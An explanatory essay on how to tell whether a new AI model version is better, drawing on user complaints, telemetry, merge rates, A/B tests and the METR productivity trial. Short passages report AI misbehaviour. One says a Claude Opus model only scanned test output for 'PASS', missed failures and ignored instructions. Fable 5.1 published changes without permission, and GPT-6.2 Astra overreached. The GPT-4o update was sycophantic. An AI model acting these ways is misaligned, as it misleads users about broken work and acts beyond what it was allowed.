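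According to snowan's notes on *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, and the overlapping faults produced contradictory reports. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality on purpose because of demand. The company has the most to lose if that is untrue, but the dates, the garbled output and the uneven effects across services all make a fault more likely than a deliberate cut in quality.

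### A lower default and two mistakes in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude returned in March 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* quoted a senior director at the chip company AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Anthropic first pointed to a lower default setting that users could change. Axios also suggested that people might simply be getting used to what had once felt magical.

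Users do habituate, but slowly. At the rate Chen and colleagues measured in arena votes, the share of "both are bad" verdicts would have risen by only about 2.6 percentage points over the six or seven weeks of these complaints. If people at work get pickier at a similar rate, habituation could have added to the discontent, but it would hardly have made Claude seem unfit for complex engineering in that time.

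In April Anthropic published a fuller explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the trouble to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it began clearing the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug then repeated the deletion at every turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
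- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls within 25. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The weights hadn't changed, and the API was unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that people described very different symptoms because each change reached different users at different times. Someone who resumed old sessions might complain of forgetfulness in early April, while a colleague who always started new ones might notice only the lower effort.

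Anthropic had tested these changes. Its tests of medium effort showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, which it considered a fair trade-off, but many users disagreed. The program displayed notices on how to raise the setting, yet most people stayed on medium, so a vendor can't assume that people who keep a default are content with it. The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only when it ran a broader set of tests and removed lines of the system prompt one at a time to measure each line's effect.

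The deletion bug was harder to find. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most of Anthropic's own sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause, and afterwards promised that more of its staff would use the public build.

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints reflected real problems caused by the harness, not the models. Asking a model about its own settings is a poor substitute for a test. An analyst quoted by Axios had asked Claude what had happened, and according to Claude's answer, the reduction affected every Anthropic product, including the claude.ai website. Anthropic's later account covered only Claude Code, Claude Cowork and a toolkit for building agents.

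### Three releases in autumn 2026

Complaints about a single release can have several causes. Users complained about the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra soon after it came out in September. According to 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人* (2026), a Chinese news report, the product lead for Codex announced that his team had found three kinds of problem. Skills (reusable sets of instructions) that people had written for earlier models were triggering too often, or stopping the new model from checking its work. An optional experiment in how Codex managed the conversation could make the model stop early or answer old messages, and had affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some misconfigured servers had measurably lowered quality for a small part of the traffic. None of these problems with old prompts, the harness and serving would have lowered the model's benchmark scores in a clean test.

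GPT-6.2 Astra is a harder case. It was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, yet several prominent early testers condemned it on release day. The Chinese outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable eight minutes after launch. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found it unstable and odd, and saw no clear progress over its predecessor. Keverenge described a project that performed worse after days of attempted improvements.

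OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed them. This may well apply to Shumer's verdict, which was published eight minutes after launch and so must rest almost entirely on earlier testing. But it can't explain all the complaints, because Mowshowitz still found that most feedback was negative ten days after launch. He also quoted the launch announcement, in which Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with".

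新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) reports that the developer Theo Browne called GPT-6.2 Astra OpenAI's worst release ever, but also said that it caught problems other models missed, wrote noticeably better code, operated a computer extremely well and was world-class at 3D work and games. Arena's randomly assigned sessions showed only small differences between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, but the median task there took 19 minutes, whereas some of the angriest testers had left the model working for days. Most likely, GPT-6.2 Astra improved at hard, well-defined problems but disappointed many people on long, loosely specified jobs. Running the same long jobs on both versions in one harness would test this.

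Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released eight days earlier, had a warmer reception. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked it to turn a small USB keyboard with a few lit keys into a games console. It worked out how to control the keys, for which there were no public instructions, and wrote six playable games on the first try. It did less well when he asked for an engaging reconstruction of a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was childish. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions. He tried Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month, so rising standards can't explain why he liked Fable so much better. However, he knew which model he was using and chose the tasks himself.

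People who saw little improvement in Fable 5.2 may also have been right. Mowshowitz found Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 better for editing and kept Fable for other work. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort as the default for most tasks. On the company's benchmark charts, Fable's lead over Opus ranged from minimal to large, with a big gain on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. We would expect this pattern when everyday tasks don't need a more capable model.

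### Behaviours that recur in complaints

Many complaints are more about how a model works with people than about whether it can solve the problem. People complained that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra stopped early, and that GPT-6.2 Astra explained its work in summaries that were hard to read. Some models read requests too literally or otherwise miss their purpose. Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems and yet struggle to work out what the user wanted.

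Models still ignore standing instructions, the problem the security start-up had in 2025. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026), a collection of forum posts from an anonymous site critical of AI, quotes a user whose Claude Opus ran a set of tests and searched the output for the word "PASS". It missed four failures and kept working this way despite explicit instructions not to. A user can't tell from the outside whether a model overlooked a failure or concealed it, and may rely on broken work either way. Another user complained that Fable 5.1 kept publishing changes without permission. Others in the same discussions found Fable extraordinarily useful.

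A complaint of this kind describes a symptom, and the cause may lie outside the model. In September the Codex experiment caused early stopping. In the spring Anthropic's deletion bug caused forgetfulness and repetition, and the company's word limit could make explanations harder to follow. Before attributing a behaviour to the model itself, an investigator should reproduce it in a second harness.

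Conflicting reports about a model's disposition can also both be accurate if they describe different settings, such as programming and handling patient records. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as prone to doing more than the user intended. He also quotes SemiAnalysis, which gave it 37.6% on the alignment tasks in GDPx, four times the previous best. Much of that gain came from health and insurance tasks, where Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data.

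### What the number of posts can and can't establish

The number of complaints about a version depends on more than its quality. If $N$ people use it, a share $p$ of them have a bad week, and a share $r$ of those people post about it, the expected number of complaints is

$$C = N \times p \times r$$

The number of complaints alone can't show why complaints rose after a release. If a hypothetical release has 200,000 users, 5% of them have a bad week, and 1% of those people post about it, 100 complaints appear. A serious fault that doubled the share of users having a bad week would produce 200 complaints, but so would a famous critic whose post led twice as many unhappy users to speak up, or a launch that doubled the number of users.

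Silence is just as hard to interpret. In the first case, the 190,000 people who had no bad week wrote nothing, but 9,900 of the 10,000 who had one also wrote nothing. The people who post are a small, self-selected group that probably overrepresents heavy users with unusual projects. Early testers with large audiences are fewer still, and they read one another's posts, so their verdicts may not be independent even when they agree.

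Comparing complaints between groups of users is more informative. If complaints double among people who use a company's coding tool but stay level among those who use the same model version through the API, publicity is a poor explanation, because both groups probably saw the same headlines. Knowing when each group's problems began can then narrow the search to particular updates.

Complaints posted after a release rarely describe blind comparisons. The people posting them usually know which version they are using and may have read that it is bad. Even side-by-side outputs can mislead, because a model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time, and people tend to post the striking pairs. Running each version several times on the same prompt and counting the failures would be much more convincing.

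One detailed report can be more useful than many angry ones. Anthropic credited its repairs in spring 2026 to people who used the program's feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. Engineers can reproduce a problem most easily when the report gives the date, the model version, the product and its settings, the full prompt including any standing instructions, and what the model did.

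## Using telemetry

Most people who have trouble with a new version never post about it, but the tools they use may still record what they do. A vendor can compare millions of sessions before and after a release without relying on anyone's memory or willingness to answer a survey. But it is hard to tell what an action means. A programmer may accept a suggested line because it is right, or because it gives her something to rewrite.

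The earliest signals are usually the least informative about whether users achieved their goals. Accepting a suggestion takes a second and provides little evidence that the finished program will work. A user who returns to an older version, however, may be drawing on weeks of experience with both.

### Accepted suggestions

Early AI coding assistants suggested code as programmers typed, and the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched 2,047 survey responses from GitHub Copilot users to about four weeks of their logs. Of all the measures they tried, acceptance rate best predicted how productive people said the tool made them. The share of accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes did not predict this. They concluded that a rough template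 can help as much as a perfect but obvious line of code.

Even the best predictor, acceptance rate, had a correlation of only 0.24 with reported productivity, so it accounted for about 6% of the differences between users ($0.24^2 \approx 0.06$). All the users had the same model, so the study can't show whether acceptance rises when a new version is more useful. The rate also depends on who is coding and when. Users in the United States accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends but 21.2% during working hours, so a release that attracted more hobbyists could look like an improvement. A vendor could also raise the rate by splitting each suggestion in two, which would often turn one acceptance into two.

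Agents have made acceptance even less informative, because they edit many files and run commands in response to one request. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Approvals therefore rise with experience even if the model stays the same, and automatic approvals don't reflect a user's judgement of the work.

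### Code that survives

If users throw away much of what an agent writes, the agent has probably wasted some of their time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agent-written code was kept in almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 59% of the agents' code survived into a commit (a saved change in the project's history), and developers deleted most of the rest.

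In the first release of the same dataset, the figure was 44%, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). Better models could explain the rise, but the dataset also grew from about 6,000 sessions, so the newer figure covers different people and projects.

Users may also keep more code because they check less of it. When agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65% of their output survived, compared with 56% when people and agents both wrote it. The commits written almost entirely by agents also introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Low survival can be harmless, because code that is soon discarded can still be very useful. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that agents make it easy to build several prototypes and keep only one.

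Other researchers follow code for months after a project has accepted it, and they disagree about whether agents' code lasts as long as people's. To find out why, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The result for Devin, a more autonomous agent, depended on whether the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did after the adjustment, no more than chance would produce.

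The second method is more sensible, because a team that rewrites a 5,000-line module has made one decision, not 5,000. The same problem would arise when comparing two model versions, since a few large rewrites could determine the result. Measuring long-term code survival also takes too long to guide an upgrade. Rahman and colleagues followed code for at least five months, and a newer version is often available by then.

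### Interruptions and corrections

Logs of conversations with agents also record when people object to the work. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) counts a message as pushback if the user corrects the agent, stops it before it finishes, or changes the approach because of what it did. Answering the agent's question or giving it the next task doesn't count. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in some other way on about 46%.

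Fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean a model is better, because the interruption rate also depends on how experienced its users are. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. New users tended to check each action beforehand, but experienced users let the agent run and stepped in when they saw a problem. If a new version attracted many beginners, the overall interruption rate could fall even if nobody found the model better.

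People also interrupt Claude for different reasons, most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, but 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself assigned these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

The length of time that agents work unsupervised is just as hard to interpret. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If better models had been the only cause, the figure should have jumped at each release, but it rose smoothly. Anthropic suggests that it also rose because users came to trust the tool, tried more ambitious tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

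Combining signals makes telemetry easier to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If staff had just stopped paying attention, the success rate would probably not have risen. The number of attempts needed to fix a problem also matters. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) notes that Agent Arena's steerability score counts both turns without corrections and the burden of repeated corrections, so an agent that has to be corrected five times for the same problem scores lower than one that has to be corrected once.

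### Merged changes

A merged pull request is closer to the user's goal, because someone has decided to add the agent's work to the project. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. Maintainers merged 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 65% from Cursor, 59% from Claude Code, 54% from Devin and 43% from GitHub Copilot.

These figures don't give a reliable ranking of the agents. In another sample, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the odds of a merge were about three times as high for Claude as for Cursor, with no significant difference between Claude and Codex. Only 459 of the pull requests in the larger sample came from Claude Code, and agents differ in which projects and tasks they work on. Their pull requests also get different amounts of scrutiny, and an owner who approves changes to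 her own project may hardly review them. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that half the decisions on Codex's pull requests came within an hour, while the median for Copilot's was 13 hours.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 fixes that agents had written to make software run faster or use fewer resources. Projects merged only about a third of the fixes from agents with little or no track record in that project, but 70% from agents with the strongest record. The researchers then ran 30 of the merged fixes. Only 18 delivered the promised improvement, and 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. METR's maintainers, who rejected about half of the patches that passed automatic tests, applied a stricter standard than many projects seem to.

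The best evidence on merges after a version change comes from the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Developers had access to the model for three days in 2026 before a directive suspended it, and regained access on 2 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared the same developers' pull requests in each period. During the suspension, developers named Opus 4.8 instead in about three-quarters of their requests. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval: −1.4 to 4.3 points).

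This design avoids many of the problems of comparing agents. The developers didn't choose when they lost access to the model, and their mix of work hardly changed. We can rule out a large rise in the merge rate, but usefulness could still have risen a lot. About 70% of the requests were for the developers' own repositories, where they may have merged nearly everything that worked. Fable 5 could also have helped them finish sooner or attempt harder changes, neither of which would necessarily raise the share merged.

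### Returning to a tool or to an old version

Retention is the share of users who are still using a product after a given time. It reflects their whole experience, including problems that appear only after weeks. But people may stay because their employer pays for the product or because moving their work elsewhere would be tedious. Hours of use are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A faster version might reduce that figure by finishing the same work sooner, or raise it by making more tasks worth attempting.

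Going back to an old version is more informative than leaving the product, because the user has tried both versions and can keep the rest of her setup. In the first three days that developers had Fable 5, 82% of their pull requests named it. In the two weeks after access was restored following a suspension, 27% did. Many had apparently found Opus 4.8 good enough, though price, usage limits or habits formed during the suspension could also have kept them there. People were also probably keen to try Fable 5 when it launched.

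A user's switch between model versions can count as a judgement about them only if both remain available. GPT-4o, for example, was at first unavailable after GPT-5 launched. Cawley (2026), in *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*, reports that companies drop older models quickly, but changed defaults and retirement notices may explain some of that movement. Logs should therefore record whether the user, an administrator or the vendor chose the version.

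### A/B tests between versions

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions during the same period and compares what they do. Both groups should contain similar shares of beginners and hobbyists, which deals with several of the problems above.

The size of the groups determines how small a difference the test can detect. If a share $p$ of users return the following week and each group has $n$ users, the standard error of the difference is about

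$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 5,000 users in each group and about 60% returning, the standard error of the difference in return rates is about one percentage point. A three-point drop would be fairly clear, but a one-point drop could easily be chance. Counting every session or suggestion separately would make the test look more precise than it is, because one person may contribute hundreds.

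Companies sometimes add a survey because even a fair comparison can measure the wrong thing. While testing a new Copilot model in July and August 2026, GitHub surveyed about 200 of the most active users who had received it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that 25 replied and 12% of them noticed an improvement (confidence interval 2.5% to 31.2%). GitHub didn't survey users who still had the old model, some of whom might also have reported an improvement. The answers would have been much more useful if GitHub had asked both groups without telling them which model they had.

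### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company used before changing the model in ChatGPT. It ran offline evaluations (benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness). Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking to each new version, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". After safety tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product.

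The April update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy (a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests) in the hands-on tests. OpenAI also had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update on the basis of the good metrics, despite the testers' vague misgivings.

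The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and reached the rest on Friday. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

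OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main training reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

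The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn approval and then tested whether users approved. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and testing. A user who hears that she is right to quit her job may press thumbs-up immediately, and the rating stays in the data even if she regrets the decision a month later. A longer test would help only if it measured the right outcome, since flattery might also bring people back more often.

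Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let its automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. This criticism is fair in hindsight, but the decision was harder at the time. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with a model that seems off, and that relying on such impressions feels risky. One failure doesn't show how often testers have similar misgivings about updates that turn out well. A reasonable policy would be to delay a release until someone has turned the misgivings into a specific test. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

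### Which versions people choose

Services that offer many models through one account record which ones their customers choose. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* orders models by the number of tokens they process. In October 2026, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* argued that the strongest models were becoming less attractive. A Chinese news report from the same month, 金融界's *科技巨头仍发前沿模型，但OpenRouter前十高性能模型调用量占比由55%降至14%*, reported that the share of OpenRouter usage going to the top ten high-performance models had fallen from 55% in early 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026, which fits this view.

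Customers use cheap models a lot. In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, Selland (2026) found that roughly 80% of the volume in about six weeks of OpenRouter data went to models costing less than $1 per million input tokens, while 3.3% went to models costing $5 or more. On a similar service run by the software company Vercel, open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August, and the average price per token fell by 23.2% (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

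These shares don't show that people have stopped finding stronger models useful. If total usage grew more than fourfold while the leading models' share fell from 55% to 14%, people used those models more than before. Token counts also give heavy weight to bulk work. A company that sorts a million emails with a cheap model can use more tokens than a hundred engineers who each ask an expensive model a few hard questions. Suppose the cheap group on OpenRouter costs 50 cents per million tokens on average and the expensive group $5 (both invented figures). The expensive group would account for only 4% of the two groups' combined tokens but 29% of the spending.

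金融界 reports that companies often send routine work to cheaper models and reserve the strongest for complex reasoning and professional analysis. This suggests that the extra capability isn't worth its price for many tasks. It doesn't show that people prefer the weaker models' answers, because they might choose the stronger model every time if both cost the same and answered equally fast.

To isolate preference, an analyst needs customers who can choose between two versions at similar prices and speeds, with neither set as the default. If many people move to the stronger version when its price falls, cost was holding them back. In Agent Arena, GPT-6.2 Astra was faster than GPT-6 Astra and less than half the price, so even a rapid move to it would be weak evidence that users preferred its answers. OpenRouter's totals leave out people who use a model through its maker's own subscription.

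### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Researchers can also use logs to estimate how much time AI saves. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. It calculated each person's time savings factor for each day as

$$\frac{\text{estimated time without AI}}{\text{time spent with AI}}$$

To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, METR had GPT-5 read a shortened transcript and estimate how long an experienced software engineer would need to produce the successful parts. METR told GPT-5 to ignore failed tasks and work that existed only because of the agent. To measure the time with AI, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Each period counted once, even if the person used several agents during it.

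The factors ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the staff's real productivity gains, partly because staff used AI for some jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In one sample of eight pull requests, such jobs made up about 47% of the time the work was estimated to take without AI. People in METR's later survey likewise reported larger gains in speed than in value. The transcripts also leave out work done without AI. If a researcher codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings, her overall gain is only 2.5x.

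GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of people's own, but METR had only 34 human estimates, and most of GPT-5's were longer. Several staff members also estimated their own daily time savings, and all their figures were lower than METR's calculations. The measure of time spent with AI may also be too low, because it doesn't count a half hour someone spends reading an agent's code without typing.

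The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while everyone else averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. A new version that people trust to work alone could therefore save time by letting them run more agents at once, even if it did each task no faster. But some of the extra tasks may be less valuable.

The method could be more reliable for comparing versions than for measuring the total benefit of AI. If GPT-5 estimates that tasks would take twice as long without AI as they really would, and does so for both versions, the error cancels when we divide one version's speedup factor by the other's. The comparison would still be misleading if people gave the new version different work, which they probably would if it were better.

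### Estimating research output from merged code

Thomas Kwa of METR started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research also requires thinking, writing and running experiments, so 8 times as much code doesn't mean 8 times as much research.

Kwa used a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which output depends on both code $q_n$ and other work $q_o$:

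$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of $M$ and the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $U$ is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Cobb–Douglas assumes a particular degree to which extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. When Kwa varied that degree widely, the estimate of $U$ stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 because two effects nearly cancel. The worse code is as a substitute, the less time researchers spend on coding, and so the more AI must have sped up coding for them to produce 8 times as much code.

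The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent on coding. The table gives Kwa's estimates and two calculations that use the same formula with other values of $\beta$.

| Assumptions | Gain in researcher output |
|---|---|
| Half of researchers' time spent on coding, all code equally useful (Kwa) | 2.83x |
| Same, but 30% of time spent on coding | 1.87x |
| Same, but 70% of time spent on coding | 4.29x |
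| Half of time spent on coding, AI speeds up low-stakes code more (Kwa) | 2.33x to 2.66x |
| Same, with AI using 1.83 times as many lines for the same work (Kwa) | 1.84x to 2.08x |

The last row covers verbosity. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. The models in that trial are now old, and newer ones may be either more verbose or less.

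Researchers may also be producing code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a rerun of all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. AI might make such work more than 20 times faster, while the result is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. The formula partly accounts for this by giving each extra line less value, but it assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and they may write extra code because coding with AI is fun.

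Kwa still thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, with a central estimate of about 2.5x, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was well short of a doubling. The two estimates are compatible because overall progress also depends on computing power.

The same formula can give a rough estimate of what changed between two periods. Merged code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when a stronger model, Mythos Preview, was in use. With $\beta = 0.5$, that implies about 50% more research output ($\sqrt{5.8/2.5} \approx 1.52$). Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much of the jump, since AI was already writing most of the code and the newer models don't seem much wordier. But staff may also have been using better harnesses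 or running more agents at once, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the new model.

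## Trials that compare working with and without AI

Merged code and transcripts show what people did with AI, but not how long the same work would have taken without it. Researchers using logs have to estimate that time, and survey respondents have to guess it. A randomised trial can measure it by having people do part of their work without AI.

### What random assignment adds

Developers normally choose when to use AI. If they mostly give it easy tasks, those tasks will take less time than the others even if AI doesn't help. A trial can prevent this by flipping a coin for each task to decide whether the developer may use AI.

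Having developers list their tasks before the coin flip also helps. AI can make their output look larger by leading them to write longer code or split one job into several pull requests, but it can't change the number of tasks already listed. Because each developer does some tasks with AI and some without, one very fast person can't easily distort the comparison.

Random assignment doesn't hide which tool people are using, so their expectations can still affect how they work. It also applies only to the people and tasks that enter the trial, which became a serious problem for METR.

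### METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting up anything that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task.

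On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

Becker and colleagues estimated AI's effect with the equation

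$$\log T_i = a + b A_i + c \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $A_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, $F_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation. The percentage change in time is $e^b - 1$. The forecast matters because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. A plain comparison of average times made AI look 34% slower, and the equation reduced this to 19%.

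| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% confidence interval: +2% to +39%) |

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times, and their estimates of its effect barely improved after weeks of using it.

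The evidence that the developers overestimated AI is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero, so the slowdown may have been tiny. But even if AI added only 2% to the time, the developers' belief that it had cut the time by 20% was wrong by 22 percentage points.

### Why AI might have slowed them down

Developers could choose not to use AI, so any who noticed that it was wasting their time could have stopped. Becker and colleagues therefore think that overoptimism about AI contributed to the slowdown. This was one of five explanations they found evidence for, out of 21 they examined. The other four were the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size and complexity of the code, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the models didn't have. One developer said that the model lacked information about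 an odd case of backwards compatibility that made a particular line necessary.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line that AI wrote, and 56% often had to make major changes. In the recordings that METR labelled, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

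In Becker and colleagues' trial, AI seemed to slow developers down more on familiar kinds of task, though the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. A plausible reason is that a maintainer who already knows the fix has little to gain from a suggestion, but the researchers describe their evidence about causes as speculative.

Developers could have spent some of the extra time doing more work. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though this difference could be due to chance. However, developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than those who said it hadn't, the opposite of what we would expect if larger tasks had caused the slowdown.

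Developers may also have valued something other than speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A developer who finishes slightly later but less tired could reasonably call the tool useful, even if they wrongly believe it saved time. A speed trial therefore can't settle whether a tool is useful to someone.

### Criticisms of the trial

Many critics argued that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Willison (2025) pointed out that 56% of them had never used Cursor, and suspected that AI-assisted programming takes much longer to learn than people expect. The technology executive Emmett Shear made a similar argument, according to *On METR's AI Coding RCT*. A slowdown wasn't inevitable, since one participant, Quentin Anthony, worked 38% faster with AI.

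The trial provides only limited support for this explanation. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks hardly changed the result, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The only developer thought to have more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI. But a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, later told METR that he'd had over 100 hours of experience before the trial. Including him reduces the apparent gain for experienced users from about 25% to about zero. Two developers are too few to show how hundreds of hours of practice would affect speed.

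Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, also replied to Willison that people with more experience of AI may come to rely on it and get worse at working without it. AI would then appear to save more time, even if they worked no faster with it than before.

In *Are developers finally out of a job* (Recht, 2025), the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht criticised the trial's statistics because developers chose the order of their tasks, so one task could affect the next. They might be tired by the fourth task of the day, or have learned something useful from the third. If they tended to save AI tasks for when they had less energy, those tasks would take longer for reasons unrelated to AI. Becker and colleagues hadn't heard of any developers doing this but couldn't rule it out.

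Recht also objected that the equation assumes AI changes everyone's speed by the same proportion. It didn't, since about a quarter of the developers were faster with AI. The average can still be informative when tasks are assigned at random, but it is a poor prediction for any one person. His doubts about the confidence interval matter more. The interval's lower end was only two percentage points above zero, and Becker and colleagues got a somewhat wider interval when they used a method that allowed for differences between developers as well as tasks. Still, Recht agreed that people are far too optimistic about what AI does for their productivity.

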